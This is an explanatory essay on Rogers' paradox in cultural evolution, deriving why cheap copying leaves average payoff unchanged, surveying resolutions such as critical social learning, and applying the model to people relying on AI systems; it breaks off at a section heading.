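# Rogers' Paradox and the Loss of Independent Human Exploration through Reliance on AI

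## Why cheap copying can leave a population no better off

The anthropologist Alan Rogers published the result now called Rogers' paradox in 1988. It belongs to the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how knowledge and habits pass from person to person and how the capacity to pass them on arose. In his model, people can either find things out for themselves or copy someone else. Copying takes less effort, so it spreads, and under simple assumptions it keeps spreading until the average person does exactly as well as if nobody copied. Much of the later research is about how human culture escaped this outcome, and the question has taken a new form now that people copy AI systems that learned from people.

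A person who wants to know which wild mushrooms are safe can eat a little and wait. This is individual learning, which means finding out what works through one's own trial, observation or reasoning. It takes time and effort, and it can fail. The person can instead eat whatever the neighbours eat, as long as the neighbours look healthy. This is social learning, which means adopting what someone else does or says, and it usually takes less time and effort than finding out alone. The learner's payoff is the benefit of acting correctly minus the cost of learning how. In evolutionary models, payoff stands for fitness, roughly the number of offspring, so the way of learning with the higher payoff becomes more common in the next generation.

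For real mushrooms, copying is close to pure gain. Kameda and Nakanishi, in *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, point out that if someone in the tribe died from eating a mushroom centuries ago, that information is just as useful today, so nobody has to test the mushroom again. Problems arise when the right answer changes. Suppose a poisonous lookalike sometimes spreads into the wood, so that a meal that was safe for the last generation may kill this one. Somebody then has to keep testing, but each person would rather watch, because the tester takes all the risk and the watchers get the same information. Kameda and Nakanishi treat this as a free-rider problem, like the one in public goods. The uncompensated benefit that a tester brings to others is called a learning externality. Biologists know a similar structure from foraging birds, some of which search for food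 while others follow them and eat what they find.

### What Rogers set out to test

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) addressed the dispute over sociobiology, the attempt to explain human social behaviour by natural selection. Critics argued that biology constrains culture too weakly for models of genetic evolution to explain much about why people behave differently from one another. Sociobiologists replied that if learned behaviour tended to reduce fitness, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture. They concluded that learned behaviour should tend to raise fitness, and that scientists could safely ignore how people pass it on.

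Both camps offered their premise as a general truth about culture or evolution, so one counterexample could refute it. For a counterexample, Rogers invented the "snerdwump," an imaginary species living in a changing environment, in which some individuals learn for themselves and others copy a member of the previous generation. Both premises fail for snerdwumps. Their culture evolves through natural selection but adds nothing to average fitness. This is the result people remember, and it contradicts the belief, close to the sociobiologists' premise, that natural selection would only have produced a capacity for culture if culture made its bearers fitter on average.

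Rogers still thought human culture was plainly adaptive, since it let people colonise habitats far outside the range of their primate ancestors, and he ended by asking what makes it so. Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues (2015), in *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, draw the narrow lesson that avoiding the burdens of individual learning cannot be the only reason social learning raises a population's fitness. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, note that the result is not strictly a mathematical paradox, and trace the name to the clash between the result and the apparent role of social learning in human population growth.

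### The derivation

The simplest version of the model is in *Model 18*, an online tutorial that mostly follows a formulation by Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*. Every member of the population is either an individual learner or a copier, and children inherit their parent's type. Everyone starts with a payoff of 1, and acting correctly adds a benefit b. An individual learner finds the correct behaviour with probability p and pays a cost c whether or not the search succeeds. On average, then:

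individual learner's payoff = 1 + b·p − c

Nothing in this line depends on what anybody else is doing.

A copier picks a random member of the previous generation and does what that person did, at no cost. Two things must hold for the copier to be right. The person copied must have been right, which has probability q, the share of people who were right in the previous generation. And the environment must have stayed the same since, which has probability v. (The tutorial's prose describes v as the chance of change, but its code and equations use it as the chance of stability.) If the environment does change, all the old behaviours become wrong at once. So:

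copier's payoff = 1 + b·q·v

Everything now turns on q, and q depends on how many copiers there are. Write x for their share of the population. The people who are right in any generation are the individual learners who succeeded, (1 − x)·p, plus the copiers who found a correct model in a stable environment, x·q·v. Once q has settled to a steady value, it must reproduce itself from one generation to the next:

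q = (1 − x)·p + x·q·v, which gives q = (1 − x)·p / (1 − x·v)

When almost nobody copies, q is close to p because nearly everyone available to copy is an individual learner. A lone copier earns about 1 + b·p·v, which is more than an individual learner earns when c is larger than b·p·(1 − v), that is, when the effort saved outweighs the expected loss from outdated information. If the environment changes too fast for this condition to hold, copying does not spread.

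If copying does get started, copiers leave more offspring and their share of the population grows. New copiers then increasingly copy other copiers. The behaviour they pick up still goes back to somebody's discovery, but it has been copied over several generations, and the environment could have changed in any of them. So q falls, and the copier's payoff falls with it. In a population of only copiers, no one would notice a change in the environment, and q would eventually drop to zero.

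Somewhere between these extremes the copier's falling payoff meets the individual learner's constant one. With fewer copiers than that, copying pays better and spreads; with more, it pays worse and shrinks. The population therefore settles at the crossing point, which is the equilibrium: the mix of learning strategies at which nobody gains by switching. Both types earn the same there. The individual learner's payoff has been 1 + b·p − c all along, so the copier's payoff must be 1 + b·p − c too, and so must the average. This is exactly what a population without a single copier would earn. Setting the two payoffs equal also tells us where the crossing lies:

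x = (c − b·p·(1 − v)) / (c·v)

Rogers' own model is slightly different. Its environment has only two states, its individual learners always get the answer right, and Rogers adds up the chances that a copied behaviour is one generation old, two generations old and so on. With two states, an outdated behaviour can become correct again by luck. *Rogers' Paradox*, a textbook chapter with its own simulation, rules this out by moving the environment to a completely new state at every change, and the average payoff still does not rise above that of individual learners. Changes to such details are unlikely to remove the result, because it requires only that the payoff to individual learning stays constant as copying spreads, while the payoff to copying starts higher and falls below it.

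### A worked example

Take the tutorial's numbers. Being right is worth b = 1, an individual learner succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) at a cost of c = 0.2, and the environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability v = 0.9. The formulas then give these long-run values for different shares of copiers:

| Share of copiers | Share of people who are right | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Average payoff |
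|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0% | 50% | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 83% (equilibrium) | 33% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| almost 100% | almost 0% | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The first copier in a population of independent learners gets a payoff of 1.45, while the others get 1.30. Copying then spreads to about 83% of the population, at which point it no longer has an advantage and the average payoff is back at 1.30.

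The second row shows that when half the population copies, the average payoff is higher than it was without copying. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes the same pattern in Rogers' original model, where the average payoff rises temporarily and then returns to its original level. The population can't stay at the higher average because a copier's payoff is 1.41 and an individual learner's is 1.30, so copying keeps spreading. Each additional copier makes the pool of behaviour slightly worse for the other copiers, but its own payoff doesn't reflect that harm.

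Runs of the model are much less tidy than the table. In *Model 18*, the share of copiers in a simulated population of 10,000 fluctuates around the predicted value without settling on it. During a stable period, correct behaviour becomes more common and copiers do better than individual learners. When the environment changes, every copier is wrong at once, and individual learners have the advantage until someone makes a new discovery that others can copy. The figure of 1.30 is an average over good and bad periods.

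### The same payoff with less knowledge

The share of people who behave correctly falls from half before copying to a third at equilibrium. Individual learners still succeed 50% of the time, but they are now only one person in six, and copiers are right only 30% of the time. The average benefit from correct behaviour therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Because fewer people learn individually, the average payoff lost to individual learning also falls, from 0.20 to 0.03. Both drop by one sixth of a unit, so the average net payoff stays at 0.30.

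In the model, copying therefore leaves the average payoff unchanged but lowers the share of people who are right. Reading the paradox as showing either that copying is harmless or that it makes people worse off takes only one of these results into account. Which result matters more depends on whether being right has any value that the payoff leaves out. For example, if choosing the wrong mushroom also poisons the guests, the population with copiers is worse off in a way that the payoff of 1.30 doesn't reflect.

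Rogers also measured this loss of accuracy, and called it his main result. He used the correlation between behaviour and environment, which equals 1 when everybody learns individually. At equilibrium it equals the efficiency of individual learning divided by that of social learning, where efficiency means the fraction of the possible benefit that a method delivers. With the values he used for his graph, individual learning delivers 10% and copying someone whose behaviour is up to date delivers 20%, so the correlation drops to 0.5 while average fitness stays the same.

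The ratio implies that the better copying works, the less well behaviour fits the environment. Easier copying lowers the correlation between the two, while faster environmental change raises it because more individuals then learn for themselves. Rogers suggested that this might be why simple evolutionary models had predicted the food choices of Aché foragers in Paraguay so well. The supply of different foods there may change too quickly for tradition to be much of a guide. Hunting techniques are probably easier to copy than to work out and slow to become obsolete, so he expected them to track local conditions poorly. He also calculated that for a population to copy 90% of the time and still keep a correlation of 0.9, the environment would have to change only once in 162 generations on average, which for humans is nearly 4,700 years.

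Payoff and accuracy can also diverge in real people. Kameda and Nakanishi had 300 students in Japan play a 60-round computer game in which they guessed which of two nests held a rabbit. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds, and a correct guess earned 30 yen. Players could search for imperfect information about the rabbit's current position, which cost some of them 15 yen and was free for others. Some played alone, while others sat in groups of six and saw three group members' guesses from the previous round.

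When searching cost money, fewer players paid for it if they could see others' guesses. Overall, players who could see others' guesses earned more but were no more accurate. There was a hint of better accuracy only when searching was free, so when it cost money, the extra earnings seem to have come from avoiding the fee. The higher earnings differ from what Rogers predicted. Unlike snerdwumps, these players could choose in each round whether to search or copy.

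### When the environment never changes, and when learning gets cheaper

If the environment never changes (v = 1) and the model's other parameter stays the same, old information remains accurate and copiers take over completely. The share of people who are right stays at the 50% that the original discoverers achieved, but the payoff rises to 1.5 because nobody gives up any payoff to learn. Copying therefore makes everyone better off in this case, as when people avoid a mushroom because it killed somebody centuries ago.

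Even a little change overturns this. With a 1% chance of change per generation, copiers make up about 98% of the population under the formulas, and the long-run payoff is back at 1.30. Copying is more attractive when change is rare, so more people give up looking, and each change then does more damage.

Reducing the effort of individual learning, by contrast, makes everyone better off. If c falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the environment stays as changeable as before, the equilibrium share of copiers falls from 83% to about 56%, the share of people who are right rises from 33% to about 44%, and the average payoff rises to 1.40. The paradox remains, because a population of only individual learners would also earn 1.40. The equilibrium payoff is 1 + b·p − c, which has no term for copying. As long as both kinds of learner remain, making copying easier or more accurate therefore cannot raise the average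 payoff, but making individual learning easier or more accurate can.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Rogers acknowledged that his model leaves out a great deal. Each snerdwump either looks or copies for life, and cannot switch according to how good the available information is. Copying is random, so successful individuals and useful behaviours are no more likely to be copied than others. Nobody improves on what they copy, so knowledge never accumulates across generations and the value of inherited information can only decay. A copier also cannot judge a behaviour before adopting it, or drop it after it fails.

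He cautioned that, in the model, the payoff of a behaviour does not depend on how many others do the same thing. This assumption may be reasonable for farming or foraging, but it is unlikely to hold for social behaviour, where success usually depends on what other people are doing.

These omissions leave copying with only one advantage, which is that it takes little effort. According to Kameda and Nakanishi, the cultural-evolution theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined the argument in 1995 and found it logically correct as long as copying has no other benefit. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd therefore has to identify another benefit.

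Making Rogers' model more realistic does not always help the copiers. Rendell and colleagues placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid and compared copying from anyone with copying from immediate neighbours, which is closer to how most animals learn. When individuals copied their neighbours, pure copying raised the average payoff above that of individual learners in some conditions, but in others it spread even while pushing the average below that level, a worse outcome than Rogers' equilibrium. The ability to judge a copied behaviour is a more dependable remedy. Enquist and colleagues found that learners who copy first, and try for themselves only when the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory, typically do better than pure individual learners.

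## Ways of copying that do raise a population's payoff

Boyd and Richerson (1995) showed in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* that copying raises a population's average payoff only if, besides saving effort, it makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

Better copying alone does not meet this condition. In an example from Kameda and Nakanishi, copiers consult several people and follow the majority. The copiers' payoff may fall faster or more slowly as copying spreads, but the population's average payoff still ends up equal to an individual learner's.

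Copying can make individual learning more selective. Clear evidence sometimes turns up by luck, and The Leakey Foundation's *Culture the engine of human adaptation* gives the examples of Goodyear, who spilled rubber on a hot stove, and Fleming, who noticed mould in his petri dishes. Most people never get such a cue. People who can copy can reserve individual learning for when it takes little effort and is accurate, whereas those who can't copy must rely on whatever evidence they have. According to Becoming Human's *Cumulative culture*, natural selection can then produce a population that copies most of the time and is still better off, on average, than one without culture.

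Copying can also make learning cumulative, so that each person starts from what others have worked out and spends effort improving it. Even the simplest models of selective learning, which leave out this improvement, overturn Rogers' result.

### Copying first and judging the result

The best-known solution is critical social learning, which Enquist and colleagues proposed. A critical learner copies a random member of the previous generation and then judges whether the behaviour works. If it works, the learner keeps it with no loss of payoff. If it doesn't, the learner tries to find the right behaviour alone, which lowers its payoff by c, and uses whatever it finds, even if that doesn't work.

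Suppose that everyone learns this way and that nobody misjudges a result. As before, q is the share of people who are right, v the chance that the environment stays the same, p the chance that individual learning succeeds and b the benefit of being right. A copied behaviour is right with probability q·v. In the remaining cases the learner searches and succeeds with probability p:

q = q·v + (1 − q·v)·p, which gives q = p / (1 − v·(1 − p))

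critical learner's payoff = 1 + b·q − c·(1 − q·v)

With the values from the earlier example (b = 1, p = 0.5, c = 0.2, v = 0.9), q is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. Copying alone gives the right answer in 82% of cases, so only 18% of people have to search. The average payoff is 1.87, compared with 1.30 for a population that never copies.

That 18% is hardly more than the 17% who learn individually in Rogers' equilibrium, where only a third of people are right. The difference in how many people are right must therefore come from who learns individually and when. In Rogers' equilibrium, 17% learn individually in every generation, whether or not anything has changed, while critical learners do so when what they copied has failed.

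The contrast between Rogers' population and a population of critical learners is sharpest just after the environment changes. Nobody yet knows the right answer, so every search is exploration, meaning individual learning that yields information the population did not already have. In Rogers' population, one person in six explores and 8% of people are right. If the environment then stays the same and the share of copiers does not change, that figure rises to 15% and then 21% over the next two generations. In a population of critical learners, everyone finds that the copied behaviour fails and explores, and half of them are right immediately. Over the next two generations, this rises to 75% and then 88%, while the share of people who need to search falls to a half and then a quarter.

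Critical learners also do better as they become more common, unlike pure copiers, who do worse. A lone critical learner among individual learners has a payoff of about 1.62, and each additional one gives others more people to copy who are right. In the simulation in *Model 18*, critical learners took over almost the whole population. Their average payoff dipped whenever the environment changed, but never below that of individual learners, because at worst they all have to search.

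Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning is evolutionarily stable under most conditions, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can spread. The exceptions are when copying is very inaccurate, when the environment changes very fast, and when copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning. The success rate of individual learning made little difference.

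### Trying alone first

Conditional social learning reverses the order. The learner tries alone first, at cost c, and copies only if the attempt fails:

q = p + (1 − p)·q·v, which again gives q = p / (1 − v·(1 − p))

conditional learner's payoff = 1 + b·q − c

The share of people who are right is again 91%, since in both cases a person ends up wrong only if both methods fail. The payoff is lower, at 1.71, but still far above 1.30. It is lower because everybody makes an individual attempt, which reduces their payoff, even though many could have copied the right answer without any reduction.

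Which order is better depends on how much searching and copying each reduce a learner's payoff. A critical learner skips searching whenever copying works, and a conditional learner skips copying whenever searching works. If copying doesn't reduce payoff, as in this example, conditional learners gain nothing by skipping it. In simulations by Rendell and colleagues, where copying did reduce payoff, the advantage typically shifted from conditional to critical learners once searching reduced payoff about ten times as much as copying did.

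### When people accept wrong answers

Both calculations assume that people can tell whether a behaviour works. This assumption is reasonable for a mushroom that makes people sick within the hour, but much less reasonable for one that damages the kidneys days later.

Let a be the chance that a learner accepts a wrong answer as right, and assume that nobody rejects a right one. For critical learners the equations become:

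q = (1 − a)·p / (1 − v + v·(1 − a)·p)

payoff = 1 + b·q − c·(1 − a)·(1 − q·v)

A conditional learner makes the same mistake about the result of the individual attempt, and so fails to copy when copying would have helped:

q = p / (1 − v·(1 − p)·(1 − a)), with a payoff of 1 + b·q − c

The table applies these formulas to the same example. For comparison, when everyone learns alone, people are right 50% of the time and their payoff is 1.30.

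| Chance of accepting a wrong answer (a) | Critical learners who are right | Their payoff | Conditional learners who are right | Their payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 1.87 | 91% | 1.71 |
| 0.50 | 77% | 1.74 | 65% | 1.45 |
| 0.82 | 50% | 1.48 | 54% | 1.34 |
| 0.91 | 32% | 1.31 | 52% | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 20% | 1.20 | 51% | 1.31 |

Critical learning still works when people often fail to spot wrong answers. If they accept half of the wrong answers they meet, 77% of them end up right, because when one person misses an error, the next person to consider copying it may catch it.

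Above about 0.82, however, critical learners are right less often than people who all learn alone. They still earn more up to about 0.91, because searching lowers their payoff and they rarely do it, so payoffs don't push the population back towards individual learning. Rogers' equilibrium had the same split between payoff and accuracy. Above about 0.91, critical learners earn less as well, and individual learners can spread among them until both types earn 1.30, which brings back the paradox.

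Conditional learners never fall below either benchmark. Without judgment, a conditional learner keeps the result of its own attempt and so behaves like an individual learner, while a critical learner copies blindly. Copying first yields a higher payoff when judgment is good, but trying first limits the damage when judgment is bad.

These thresholds are illustrations, not real-world measurements, and they depend considerably on the assumptions. For instance, the accuracy threshold is the point where 1 − a equals (1 − v) / (1 − v·p). If the environment changed in 30% of generations instead of 10%, critical learners would fall behind people learning alone at an a of about 0.54.

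### When checking has a price

Judging a result can also take effort. Suppose that critical learners judge perfectly but pay a cost k every time they check, so that their payoff falls to 1.87 − k. A blind copier living among them skips the check and earns 1 + b·q·v, which is 1.82. Blind copiers can therefore invade when:

k > (1 − q·v)·(b·p − c)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.18 × 0.3, or about 0.055. A check is useful only in the 18% of cases where the copied answer is wrong, and in those cases it leads to a search worth 0.3 on average. Each member therefore gains less from checking as the population gets better at it, so checking has the same free-rider problem as searching does in Rogers' model.

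This version of the paradox is milder, though. With a checking cost of 0.1, blind copiers spread to about 56% of the population. The share of people who are right falls to 74%, and the average payoff falls to 1.67, from 1.77 if everyone checked. As errors become more common, checking becomes worthwhile again, which stops the decline well above 1.30. People stop checking altogether, and the payoff returns to Rogers' level, only when a check costs more than about 0.21, slightly more than an individual search. These figures, too, hold only for the example's numbers.

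### Copying when one's own evidence is weak

Kameda and Nakanishi modelled a kind of flexible learning that, unlike critical learning, doesn't require individuals to see whether a copied behaviour works. Their simulated individuals inherited three traits: whether they gave up some payoff to get fresh information about the environment, how clear that information had to be before they trusted it over others' choices, and how strongly they followed the majority when they copied. Individuals in a comparison population could search for information but not copy.

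Over runs of 100,000 generations, the population that could copy had a higher payoff at every tested combination of search cost and environmental change, with very few people searching. When searching cost 5.4% of the benefit of being right, fewer than 5% of its members searched, while everyone in the comparison population did.

The crucial difference is that Rogers' individual learners ignore everyone else, even when their own evidence is nearly worthless, whereas Kameda and Nakanishi's searchers copy others when their own evidence is unclear. Copying therefore makes the searchers more accurate too, as Boyd and Richerson's condition requires, and their payoff now depends on how many people copy. By Kameda and Nakanishi's reasoning, the advantage disappears when the environment is as likely to change as not, or when searching takes more from a person's payoff than it could add.

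Their rabbit-guessing experiment, in which students who could see others' guesses earned more without being more accurate, only partly fits this account. As the game went on, the gap widened between the share of people playing alone who paid to search and the share of people in groups who did, and the groups became more alike in how many members paid, as one would expect if they were approaching an equilibrium. But players never found out where the rabbit had been, so they could not tell when a copied guess had failed and reject it for that reason. The experiment is good evidence that flexible people can profit from copying, but weaker evidence that their copying improves what the group knows.

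Kharratzadeh and colleagues find a similar result with a different kind of flexibility. In their model, learners with limited cognitive resources live in a more complex environment and combine individual learning with copying. Copying spreads and raises average fitness because these hybrid learners can specialise.

### Who is available to copy

All these solutions depend on whom people can copy. In the grid simulations by Rendell and colleagues, when offspring settled next to their parents, an edge effect meant that pure copying could spread while lowering the average payoff. A copier beside an individual learner gets fresh information without having to gather it, so it does better than that neighbour and much better than copiers surrounded by other copiers. Since offspring could only replace neighbours, the two types competed along this border, where copiers had the advantage.

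Copiers in the interior meanwhile copied increasingly outdated behaviour from one another. If a mutation produced an individual learner among them, the neighbouring copiers benefited from its discoveries and soon replaced it. Rendell and colleagues also ran a version in which a low payoff reduced the chance of survival. Populations taken over by copiers shrank, and under strong selection they died out.

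Pure copying raised the average payoff mainly when there were few possible behaviours and individual learning carried a large penalty. Offspring in the model start with their parent's behaviour, and successful parents have more offspring, so selection makes useful behaviour more common nearby before anyone copies it. The gain depended on this selection and vanished when offspring started with random behaviour instead.

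Critical and conditional learning both solved the problem on a uniform grid, where critical learning worked about equally well with local and global copying. When conditions differed from place to place, a neighbour's correct behaviour might be wrong one cell away. Critical learners often copied something useless and had to search as well, so conditional learners beat them over a much wider range of conditions. When individuals on a varied grid copied from anywhere, copying strategies mostly failed to spread because the individuals being copied often faced a different problem. Where conditional learning did spread, it hardly raised the average payoff.

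Trying alone first also has an advantage when a behaviour that is almost right earns something, as it does in this model. A critical learner who rejects a near miss and then fails to find the right answer ends up with a random behaviour, while a conditional learner whose own attempt fails keeps the near miss it copies. Where there were only a few possible behaviours and individual learning carried a large payoff penalty, pure copying could even beat both strategies. Rendell and colleagues suggest pottery decoration and rug weaving as real cases, because a beginner's own design may well be poor while most existing designs are pleasing enough.

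### The social learning tournament

Researchers designed the strategies in these models, so better ones might exist. To look for them, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) organised a computer tournament that anyone could enter, described in *Why Copy Others?*. Each of the 104 entries was a set of rules for simulated individuals, who faced 100 possible behaviours with different and changing payoffs. In each round an individual could try out a new behaviour, observe what others were doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only using a known behaviour earned a payoff, so individuals gave up earnings whenever they spent a round learning.

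The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would do best. Heavy copiers did well because the individuals they observed were usually performing the best behaviour they knew. Those individuals had already abandoned behaviours that worked poorly, so copiers received a filtered selection without having to judge anything themselves. Saved effort can't explain the copiers' success, because they did well even when learning alone took no more effort than copying. Discountmachine also gave less weight to older information, which reduces the danger of relying on outdated behaviour.

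Rogers' copiers, who choose at random, have neither advantage, so the tournament shows a benefit of copying that his model leaves out. But a population of tournament winners isn't necessarily better off than one that learns alone, because a strategy wins by beating the other entries, and Rogers' copiers also beat individual learners when copiers are rare. The filter also works only if someone earlier in the chain of copying tries new things and drops the failures.

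A follow-up by Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, examined how heavy copying affected populations' knowledge in these simulations. Populations that copied more knew more behaviours and kept that knowledge for longer. However, they used fewer of these behaviours, because individuals concentrated on a small set with high payoffs. When the environment changed, the population could draw on the behaviours it had not been using.

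### Building on what others have found

In most of these models, copying can at best pass on a correct answer unchanged. But human knowledge also improves as it passes from person to person, which is the cumulative part of Boyd and Richerson's answer. If copying brings a learner up to the level others have reached, the same individual effort achieves more than it could from scratch.

Cumulative improvement can explain why culture is beneficial once it exists better than it can explain how culture began. Boyd and Richerson (1996) note that culture is common among animals but cumulative culture is rare. Outside humans, they consider only birdsong dialects and perhaps some chimpanzee behaviours well documented. They argue that the capacity for cumulative culture brings no such benefit while it is rare, because the first individual able to learn a complex skill from others has no complex skills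 around to learn.

Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, examined how copying might improve individual discovery. In their simulations, individuals combined simple items, such as a sharp stone and a branch, into new ones that could be used in further inventions. When individuals copied recipes from the most successful individual, the population discovered more items, but progress soon levelled off as the number of possible combinations grew. Populations that could also learn which kinds of items tend to go together discovered roughly twice as many items. Their members learned something from every copied recipe about what else might work, so copying made their own guesses more accurate. The extra gain was in the variety of items the population discovered, not in the average individual's success rate.

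The same researchers gave the task to 1,243 people, some alone and some in groups where they could copy one another. Some saw pictures of familiar objects, and others saw abstract symbols that followed the same rules. People who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could copy. Participants evidently needed to understand the objects to produce anything worth copying, and they had acquired that understanding, largely from other people, long before the experiment.

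*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu et al., 2020) examined how people mix the two kinds of learning over longer periods, using online programming competitions in which contestants could see and reuse each other's code. Progress came mainly from "pragmatists", who switched between copying and innovating as the situation required. Habitual copiers and people who always wrote their own solutions contributed less. The models of flexible learning would predict this result, but contestants chose their own approach, so the pragmatists may have succeeded partly because better programmers know when to copy.

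## The view that copying AI repeats Rogers' paradox

An AI system such as ChatGPT learned mostly from text that people wrote. Asking it a question is therefore a form of social learning, and usually takes less effort than finding a knowledgeable person. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky added such a system to Rogers' model in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) and found that the system on its own leaves the population no better off. The journal version appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026.

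### Adding an AI system to Rogers' model

The simulation contains 1,000 agents representing people. At each step, the environment has a 1% chance of changing, which makes everyone's behaviour wrong. Agents who behave correctly survive the step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. New agents replace those who die and, apart from rare mutations, inherit a survivor's way of learning.

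An individual learner finds the correct behaviour 66% of the time. Collins and colleagues reduce this by a twentieth, to 62.7%, as a penalty for learning. Since 93% of the successful learners survive, a population of individual learners settles at what they call a "collective world understanding" of 0.58.

The AI takes on the population's average at the end of every step, and copying it carries no penalty. If 58% of people are right, someone who copies the AI has a 58% chance of being right. After 200,000 steps, the population with AI was still at 58%. Collins and colleagues then made the AI relatively more attractive by raising the penalty for copying other people or making them less reliable to copy, and the equilibrium did not change.

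This happens because, as in Rogers' model, a more attractive source draws more copiers until copying is no better than individual learning. The equations printed in the paper don't quite produce this balance, because they give a copier at most 0.93 × 0.58, or about 0.54, which is below the individual learner's 0.58 whatever the mix of learners. The result therefore depends on the simulations and on Rogers' general argument, which holds whenever both kinds of learner persist.

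This AI also adds no information, because copying the average is as likely to succeed as copying a random person. A real system might do better by combining answers. If 58% of a large group of independent people are right, the majority answer is almost certainly right. But majority copying did not prevent the paradox in Kameda and Nakanishi's example, and the same reasoning applies to a more accurate AI.

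### What the figure of 0.58 can hide

Collins and colleagues model the disadvantage of individual learning as a lower chance of success. In their simulation, payoff depends only on being right. In Rogers' model, individual learning lowers the learner's payoff without affecting accuracy, so payoff and accuracy can diverge. Collins and colleagues' simulation can't represent people saving effort while knowing less.

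We can use the formulas from the first section to estimate roughly what this leaves out. Suppose individual learning instead reduced the learner's payoff by a twentieth of its expected benefit. Then 66% of people would be right without copying and about 63% with it. This loss is small because the reduction is small. If the reduction were a fifth of the expected benefit, the share who are right with copying would fall to about 53%.

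Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, does separate the two. People in this model can ask an AI or find out for themselves, and what they write trains the next AI. At equilibrium, the cost of finding out determines how reliable the AI is. In the simplest case, finding out always works and asking is free. Finding out then earns b − c and asking earns b·q, where b is the benefit of being right, c the cost of finding out and q the AI's reliability. The two are equal when:

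q = 1 − c/b

If finding out for oneself uses up a fifth of the benefit of being right, the AI ends up right 80% of the time, although everyone would be right if they all found out for themselves. Copying human knowledge more faithfully can't raise this figure for long, because more people then stop finding out for themselves. Making individual learning easier can raise it, just as it raised the average benefit in Rogers' model.

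### Deciding before or after seeing the answer

Collins and colleagues tested an access rule that made the AI unavailable, before people saw its answer, whenever copying it was less likely to succeed than individual learning. People relied on the AI much less, but the equilibrium stayed at 0.58.

The rule fails because it compares averages. It stops people from copying the AI when the AI is worse than they are, and lets them copy it when it is better, until that advantage disappears. It doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one, so individual learning takes no less effort and becomes no more accurate. The rule may still have a benefit that this simulation can't show. In Rogers' model, more people are right when fewer copy, so moving people away from the AI could increase knowledge even if it didn't increase payoffs.

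Critical social learning, in which people asked the AI first and learned individually if its answer failed, did raise the equilibrium. The gain was smaller when the environment changed in 10% or 50% of steps.

The previous section's formulas for critical learners show why. The table uses the simulation's success rate of 62.7% and ignores deaths, so its values differ from the simulated ones. The last column gives the largest proportion of wrong answers that critical learners can mistake for right ones without doing worse than people who all learn alone.

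| Chance of change per step | People who are right, learning alone | Critical learners who are right | Wrong answers they can afford to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 63% | 94% | 77% |
| 50% | 63% | 77% | 27% |

When the environment changes slowly, critical learning helps even with very poor judgment, because a discovery stays useful for a long time. In a fast-changing environment, critical learning helps less and requires much better judgment. The agents in the simulation always know whether an answer worked.

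Collins and colleagues connect this strategy to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for people to be able to disregard, override or reverse an AI system's output. But the simulated gain also depends on people recognising when the output is wrong and being able to find a better answer.

### When using AI weakens people's own learning

In another variant, each use of the AI multiplies the agent's own success rate by 0.9. The rate falls from 62.7% to 56% after one use, 37% after five, and 22% after ten, and it does not recover during the agent's lifetime.

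Everyone in this variant is a critical learner, so they fall back on individual learning when the AI is wrong. As their individual learning weakens, fewer people recover from a wrong answer, and fewer discover the new right answer after the environment changes. The AI then gets worse too, because it averages their behaviour. The equilibrium falls below the level that critical learners reach when their skills stay intact.

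The population returned to a high level when people could also copy other people, even though that cost more than copying the AI. Copying people did not harm the copiers' own learning, so the population gradually shifted towards it. The population also recovered when the AI was withdrawn after a while.

Both recoveries are probably easier in the simulation than in reality. New agents arrive with their skills intact and inherit the habits of those who survived, so selection can replace a damaged population within a few dozen steps. Real people whose skills have faded remain in the population and may not notice the loss. The factor of 0.9 is also an assumption, and experiments with real users are needed to test whether AI use has such an effect.

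### Choosing among several AI systems

Because people can choose among many AI systems, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to three systems. One learned from people who had copied in the previous step, another from people who had learned individually, and the third from everyone. People also differed in how good they were at individual learning. Without guidance on how to learn, the population settled at 0.578, again almost the same as a population of individual learners.

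Bhatt and colleagues then added an orchestrator, a program that chooses how each person learns at each step. The equilibrium rose to 0.926, even though people could copy only those within five places of them and one of the three AI systems was always unavailable.

Like the access rule, the orchestrator chooses before anyone sees an answer, but it has far more information. It tracks the expected performance of every person and every AI separately for each state of the environment. It can send one person to a neighbour who is likely to be right and tell another, who is good at individual learning, to search.

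The orchestrator can also identify the current state of the environment, which makes changes much easier to notice. The result is therefore best read as showing how much a population could gain from very good information about its sources, and an orchestrator with less information would presumably achieve less.

Bhatt and colleagues also ran an experiment with real people, and the gains were much smaller. Participants answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and could, for a fee, hand a question to another person or to Llama-3-70B, a language model. They had to accept the answer they got. In a pilot without helpers, people got about 60% of the questions right. They got 58% right with helpers but no guidance, and 61% with suggestions about which helper to use. Accuracy reached 65% when anyone who had answered wrongly had to hand over the next question of the same difficulty.

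People were poor at choosing when to get help, and guidance improved their choices by a few percentage points. The experiment did not test the paradox itself, because the AI did not learn from the participants' answers.

### How often an AI should learn from its users

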